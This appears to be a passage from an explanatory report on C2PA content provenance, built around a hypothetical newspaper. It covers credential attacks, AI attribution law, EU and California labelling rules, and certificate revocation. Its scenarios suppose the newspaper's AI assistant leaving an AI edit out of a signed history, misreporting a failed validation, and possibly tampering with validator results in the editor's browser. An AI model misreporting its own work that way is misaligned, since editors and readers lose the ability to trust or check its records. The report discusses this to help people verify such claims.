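When labels make other pictures more credible, unsigned pictures may seem less credible by comparison, even if nobody becomes more suspicious of them. A bystander who posts her own unsigned photograph of the minister in the car park might then persuade fewer people than the Courier would with a stranger's picture and a false capture claim.

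### How a display can mislead

An accurate edit history can mislead people if an app shows too little of it. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who makes a trivial change to a genuine photograph with a generative tool. The tool signs the result and correctly records that AI modified part of the picture. An app that reads only the tool's watermark might then label the photograph AI-generated or AI-modified, which gives people a reason to dismiss it.

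Their advice to show readers where an edit occurred would let them tell the removal of a bystander from a retouched patch of sky if they had the Courier's honest manifest. The dishonest manifest records no AI edit, so there would be no location to show.

In the second scenario, the attacker strips the manifest and watermark from an AI-generated picture, takes a screenshot of it, and uses a stolen certificate to sign the screenshot with a false claim that a camera captured it. A validator can warn people if somebody has reported the theft and the validator's list of trusted signers is up to date. Otherwise, an app may present the picture as a camera photograph.

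The third scenario doesn't involve a signature. An attacker changes the date in a photograph's ordinary metadata to make an old disaster look current, and an app displays that date as provenance. The attacker could also paste the Content Credentials logo onto any picture. Young and colleagues suggest teaching people what the logo indicates and how to interact with it, since a pasted logo has no credential behind it.

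To avoid such confusion, they want public tools to consider showing only "high-confidence" results and leaving weaker signals to forensic investigators. They tested this idea on 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. Twenty gave high confidence, each because a valid manifest, in the file or recovered through a watermark, matched the file exactly.

"High confidence" here means that the file is the one somebody signed and that its assertions are unchanged. Young and colleagues say they can also affirm that the assertions are accurate when Microsoft signs the file and both generation and signing happen online. Otherwise, they acknowledge, a manifest that passes validation may still contain arbitrary statements. The Courier's dishonest manifest would therefore get a high-confidence result, and a reader who saw "high confidence" on a badge would probably misunderstand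 it.

They also recommend that apps show which signatures come from low-security devices, although C2PA had no guidance on how to display this when they wrote. Showing it would help with the stolen certificate, but not with an assistant that has permission to use a well-protected key.

### When the assistant reports its own check

The picture editor may not see a badge either. Suppose the Courier's assistant edits the photograph, writes the history, gets it signed, runs a validator and sends her the message "Credentials verified, no AI edits." She can check the first claim by running a validator herself, but the second only repeats what the assistant wrote in the history.

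| Step | What she can check with an independent validator |
|---|---|
| The assistant edits the picture | Nothing about which edits it made |
| It writes the history | The required form, but not whether the history is true |
| It gets the manifest signed | Whose certificate it has, and whether the signature fits |
| It runs a validator | Everything, by running the check again |
| It reports the result | Whether the report matches her own result |

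For this to be a real check, she should test the published file, not a copy the assistant sends her. C2PA's deployment guidance recommends the public Verify website, where anyone can upload a file. She should open the site herself, on a device the assistant can't control. Young and colleagues warn that a malicious program on the same device could intercept and change the result from a properly working validator. An assistant that operates her browser would be well placed to do this.

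Suppose the publishing software recompressed the picture after signing, so it no longer matches the hard binding. The assistant tells the editor that the file is valid, either because it never ran the check or because it misreported the failure. When she runs her own validator, it finds the mismatch, and she knows the assistant was wrong. Less obvious differences between the two results may arise because validators sometimes disagree. Running her own check is worth the minute it takes, because AI models have claimed to run code that they had no means of running.

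Now suppose the assistant ran the validator and reported the result correctly, but left the generative fill out of the history. The editor's check also returns "trusted", and so would any further check. These results give her no new reason to believe the history, because each check tests the same record. Jia and colleagues make the general point that agreement between signals is informative only when we understand how the signals depend on one another.

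She can still correct the wording of the message by running her own check. Verify can show her a signer, a trusted signature and a list of edits that includes no AI edits, but the finding "no AI edits" comes from the assistant. To test that finding, she has to compare the picture with the camera original or look at the editing program's log.

The assistant could make this easier by separating the validator's findings from the file's history. It could tell her that the validator found a trusted signature and an unchanged file, and then that the history lists no AI edits and that the assistant wrote that history.

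## Who answers for a false statement and what revocation undoes

Suppose the man missing from the Courier's photograph complains. The newspaper replies that its AI assistant removed him and wrote the edit history, and that nobody on the staff knew. That may be true, but its strength as a defence depends on whether the complaint is about who made the false statement, who is answerable for it, or who knew it was false.

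### Making, answering and knowing

Security engineers often say that a signature provides non-repudiation, meaning evidence that prevents a signer from credibly denying that it signed. If two parties protect their messages with one shared secret, either could have produced any message, so an outsider can't tell which did. A public-key signature requires a private key that only one party should have, so it can convince a judge that this party signed.

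But the judge can conclude from the signature only that somebody or something used the Courier's key. The newspaper could accept this and argue that its agent signed without its knowledge, or it could argue that somebody stole the key and that it had no part in the signing.

| Question | What the signature contributes | "Somebody stole our key" | "Our agent did it without our knowledge" |
|---|---|---|---|
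| Who made the statement? | It came through the Courier's key | Not the Courier | The Courier's own system |
| Who is answerable? | The certificate names the obvious candidate | Perhaps the thief, unless the Courier was careless with the key | Still the Courier, in most cases |
| Who knew it was false? | Nothing | The thief, presumably | Perhaps nobody |

The agent defence is strongest where the law requires knowledge. Since *Derry v Peek* (1889), English law has treated a false statement as fraud only if its maker knew it was false, didn't believe it, or was reckless about whether it was true. An editor who honestly believed the assistant's edit history hasn't committed fraud, but one who let the assistant keep signing despite knowing that it often left out AI edits might have been reckless.

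Courts have already decided whose knowledge counts when a program acts alone. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over cryptocurrency trades between two automated systems, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software and up to the time of the trades. The court limited this approach to deterministic programs, which always respond to the same input in the same way. It works less well for a language model, because the model's makers didn't write the rule that produced this edit history.

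The Courier also loses the defence once it has read the complaint and checked the camera original. It then knows the history is false and can't plead ignorance for leaving the picture online.

### Whose act it is when software acts

The law of electronic commerce mainly concerns who is answerable for an act. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every state has adopted, attributes an electronic signature to a person if it was that person's act. The official commentary counts the acts of a person's "electronic agent", a program that works without anyone reviewing each step, as the person's own. Two such agents can form a contract even if no one was aware of what they did.

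The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), is newer and also covers AI. Article 7 lets the parties to a contract agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't agreed, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to perform it. Nobody can deny that attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected, which rules out the simplest version of the Courier's defence.

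Under Article 8, the other party can't rely on an action by the system if that party knew or should have known that the system's user couldn't reasonably have expected it. For example, a buyer can't hold a shop to an obviously absurd price. The exception would seldom help the Courier, because a false list of edits looks just like a true one.

A model law has no force until a legislature enacts it. The European Law Institute expects legislation to take time, and its *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* offers terms that companies could put in their contracts in the meantime.

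In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, although another page on the site said the airline didn't give refunds after travel. Air Canada argued it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal read this as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it a "remarkable submission", and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

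The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue statement, a lack of reasonable care, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. It does not require anyone to have known that the chatbot was wrong. The tribunal also saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the website against another. By the same reasoning, the Courier could hardly excuse its false history by pointing out that a thumbnail in the camera's manifest shows the bystander.

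The case is persuasive but limited, because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts.

These rules help more in deciding whose statement a provenance record is than in deciding what consequences its maker faces for it. The reasoning behind attribution applies well here because the Courier chose the assistant, benefits from its work and can restrict its access to the key, while a reader can do none of this. However, UNCITRAL's rule applies between parties to a contract, and the US act applies to transactions. A stranger who sees the photograph online has neither a contract nor a transaction with the newspaper. The rules fit much better if the Courier licenses the picture to a magazine and promises an accurate edit history.

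The liability in Moffatt's case is harder to apply to a false edit history. Moffatt spent money because of the chatbot's answer, while most readers would have no financial loss to show. A magazine that had to pulp an issue would have one, and the missing man might have a claim under other law. UNCITRAL deliberately leaves such consequences to other rules.

### What the EU and California require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, places two duties relevant to the Courier's photograph on different parties. Article 50(2) requires the provider of a generative system to mark its output as AI-generated or AI-manipulated in a form that software can read. Systems already on the market before August have until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Article 50(4) has no such transition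 period, and requires an organisation that uses AI to make a deep fake to disclose this to the people who see it.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets both duties. A company is a provider if it develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The Courier therefore has the marking duty if it built its assistant. If it bought the system, the duty normally rests with the supplier.

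The Commission expects the provider to mark a picture when AI removes a person and this changes the picture's meaning, but it doesn't require a mark for minor crops and colour corrections. Providers don't have to keep a full record of a file's origin and changes, so an incomplete C2PA history isn't a breach in itself. If the generative tool's watermark survives in the picture, the provider may have complied even though the Courier's manifest contains no mention of AI.

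An AI system wrote the text of the false history, but that text probably doesn't need its own mark, because the European Commission excludes short labels and captions, and data that only machines read.

The picture counts as a deep fake if it would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission lists "removing passerby" among edits that may be too insignificant to count, but warns that substantial AI editing of the background in journalistic images may mislead people. Removing a stranger from the edge of the frame might not matter, but it probably does if it makes the minister appear to have stood alone.

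The agent defence fails here because the test is objective and doesn't require an intention to deceive. The Courier also can't pass the duty to the assistant or the picture editor. In the Commission's reading, an organisation that decides how and for what purposes to use a system is responsible for that use, even if it has no technical control over the system, and employees who follow its instructions aren't separately responsible.

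Even the honest manifest wouldn't satisfy the Courier's disclosure duty, because people must be able to notice the label without special tools and only software reads the manifest. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower).

Under a separate rule, the Commission wants AI agents that interact directly with people to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act. This rule wouldn't put the assistant's name in the manifest, because someone who looks at a published photograph isn't interacting with the assistant.

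Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice record a file's AI status in signed, time-stamped metadata where the format allows, and in most cases use at least two marking methods, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026). CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* adds that signatories keep existing metadata marks, where feasible, when their systems transform a file, and forbid users from intentionally removing them. The code makes more detailed provenance information optional.

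California's AI Transparency Act is narrower, covering makers of generative systems that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly users. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that, since 2 August 2026, these makers have had to include a latent disclosure in the content and offer users a manifest one. "Manifest" here means visible and does not refer to a C2PA manifest. The latent disclosure is detectable by software and must identify the provider, the system and the time of creation or alteration. The makers must also offer a free detection tool. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

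The table below applies both laws to the Courier, assuming it bought its generative tool from a large supplier and that the relevant deadlines have passed.

| Situation | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California's Act |
|---|---|---|
| AI removes the bystander and changes the picture's meaning; no mark | Supplier in breach; Courier too, if the picture is a deep fake without a visible label | Supplier probably in breach |
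| The same, but the tool's watermark survives | Supplier may have complied; Courier still needs a visible label for a deep fake | Supplier may have complied |
| The Courier signs a stranger's AI picture as a camera capture | Probably no breach by the Courier, which didn't make or alter the picture with AI | No breach by the Courier |
| The Courier labels a genuine photograph as AI-generated | Probably no breach | No breach |

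Both laws address unlabeled AI content, and neither imposes a general duty to tell the truth in a provenance record. They therefore don't cover the false capture claim, arguably the worst statement in the table, though consumer protection, defamation or contract law might still apply.

The later duties in *California Assembly Bill 853* could spread a false history further. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must detect provenance data that follow an established standard, and the Courier's dishonest manifest follows that standard. From 2028, makers of new capture devices must also offer a latent disclosure in what those devices record.

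### What revocation does

If the Courier wants to withdraw its signatures, C2PA gives it a mechanism for withdrawing the certificate. This works in four steps.

1. **The authority revokes the certificate.** It records the certificate's serial number, a revocation date and usually a reason. The standard reasons include a compromised key and a holder that has ceased to operate. None of them means "signed something false".
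2. **The validator looks for the certificate's status.** It may find a signed response from the authority attached to the manifest, or ask online. The code of Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.85.2*, a library for Content Credentials, distinguishes between a certificate that is revoked, one that isn't, and one whose status it couldn't reach.
3. **The validator establishes when the signature existed.** It relies on the token from the time-stamping authority. Google's published code, which follows version 2.4 of the specification, expects exactly one token and ignores the time-stamp if it finds none or several.
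4. **The validator compares the dates.** A signature that existed before the revocation date passes, and a later one fails. Without an accepted time-stamp, the validator has only the present to go by, so an old signature fails along with the new ones.

The fourth step follows from the trust model in the C2PA specification, under which time-stamps let validators determine indefinitely whether someone signed a claim while the credentials were valid and not revoked. Revocation therefore doesn't invalidate earlier time-stamped signatures. This makes sense after a theft, because the owner's honest signatures from before the theft are still honest. But revocation is of little use when the owner's own system signed the false statements, because those signatures also predate the revocation.

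The authority can invalidate signatures already made by choosing an earlier revocation date. In an older security document, C2PA explains that revocation "can be applied to subsets of signatures by time-stamp". But because a date only divides signatures into earlier and later ones, it can't separate true histories from false ones signed on the same afternoon.

Photo Desk may have attached to the manifest a response from the certificate authority, obtained on the day of signing, stating that the certificate had not been revoked. If so, a validator that relies on that response won't detect a revocation issued later and backdated to the week before signing.

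An attacker could use the time-stamp weakness that Golaszewski and colleagues found to make a genuine picture fail validation, by replacing its time-stamp with one later than the cut-off.

### Forty false histories among 10,000 pictures

In this invented example, the Courier's assistant signs 100 pictures a day for 100 days, all with the newspaper's one key. Five pictures each day have no time-stamp because the time-stamping service is briefly unavailable. On day 101 the newspaper finds that 40 of the 10,000 pictures carry false histories. The first was signed on day 21, and two of the 40 have no time-stamp.

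The effect of revocation depends on the date the authority chooses. The first three rows below apply to a validator that checks the current status with the authority.

| Revocation date | Pictures that still pass | False histories among them | Accurate histories that now fail |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Day 101, the day of discovery | 9,500 | 38 | 498 |
| Day 21, before the first false history | 1,900 | 0 | 8,060 |
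| Day 1, before the first signature | 0 | 0 | 9,960 |
| Any date, if the validator doesn't check | 10,000 | 40 | 0 |

Revoking the key from the day of discovery has almost no effect on the false histories. It mostly discredits pictures that lack a time-stamp because the time-stamping service failed. The Courier could have reduced that loss by adding the missing time-stamps before requesting revocation. C2PA describes a time-stamp manifest for such cases, similar to the time-stamps that people can add to a PDF later.

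Revoking from day 1 invalidates every false history, but it also invalidates 249 accurate ones for each false one. Readers would probably take those failures to mean that the pictures themselves were false, as participants did in the experiment by Feng and colleagues. If the newspaper's staff had used the same key for their own pictures, those would fail too. Photo Desk also couldn't sign anything until it had a new certificate.

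None of the rows contains a correction. A reader whose validator rejects a picture learns that the certificate is no longer good, but not that a generative tool removed somebody from the scene. To tell her that, the Courier has to republish the picture with an accurate history or issue a notice identifying the faulty file. Copies of the old file elsewhere would keep the old manifest, which doesn't link to the new one.

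Since nobody stole the key, a better first step is for the newspaper to cut off the assistant's access to the signing service, which stops new false histories without affecting the old signatures. It can then correct the 40 individually, if it knows which ones they are.

Whether the Courier can identify every false history depends on its logs. If the editing program recorded every operation, the Courier can compare all 10,000 histories with that record and list the contradictions. Without a log, it might check a random sample of 500 pictures against their camera originals and find two false histories. It would then estimate 40 false histories in total, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 140, but it would have identified only the two in the sample.

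Logs also affect the answers to the three questions at the start. They can show that the assistant, not an editor, chose to leave out the generative fill, which supports the claim that nobody knew, or that an editor ignored a warning received on day 30.

Separate keys would limit the damage from revocation, and the amount depends on how finely the Courier divides them.

| Keys | What the Courier revokes | Accurate histories from the assistant that fail | Staff pictures that fail |
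|---|---|---:|---|
| One for the whole newspaper | The only key, from day 1 | 9,960 | All signed since day 1 |
| One for the assistant | The assistant's key, from day 1 | 9,960 | None |
| A new one for the assistant each day | The keys for days with a false history | At most 3,960 | None |
| A new one for every picture | The 40 keys | 0 | None |

The third row's maximum applies if the 40 false histories fall on 40 different days. Google's Pixel 10 phones use the arrangement in the fourth row. With it, the Courier could use revocation to withdraw individual pictures, provided that it kept a record of which key signed which picture and that readers' validators checked for revocation.
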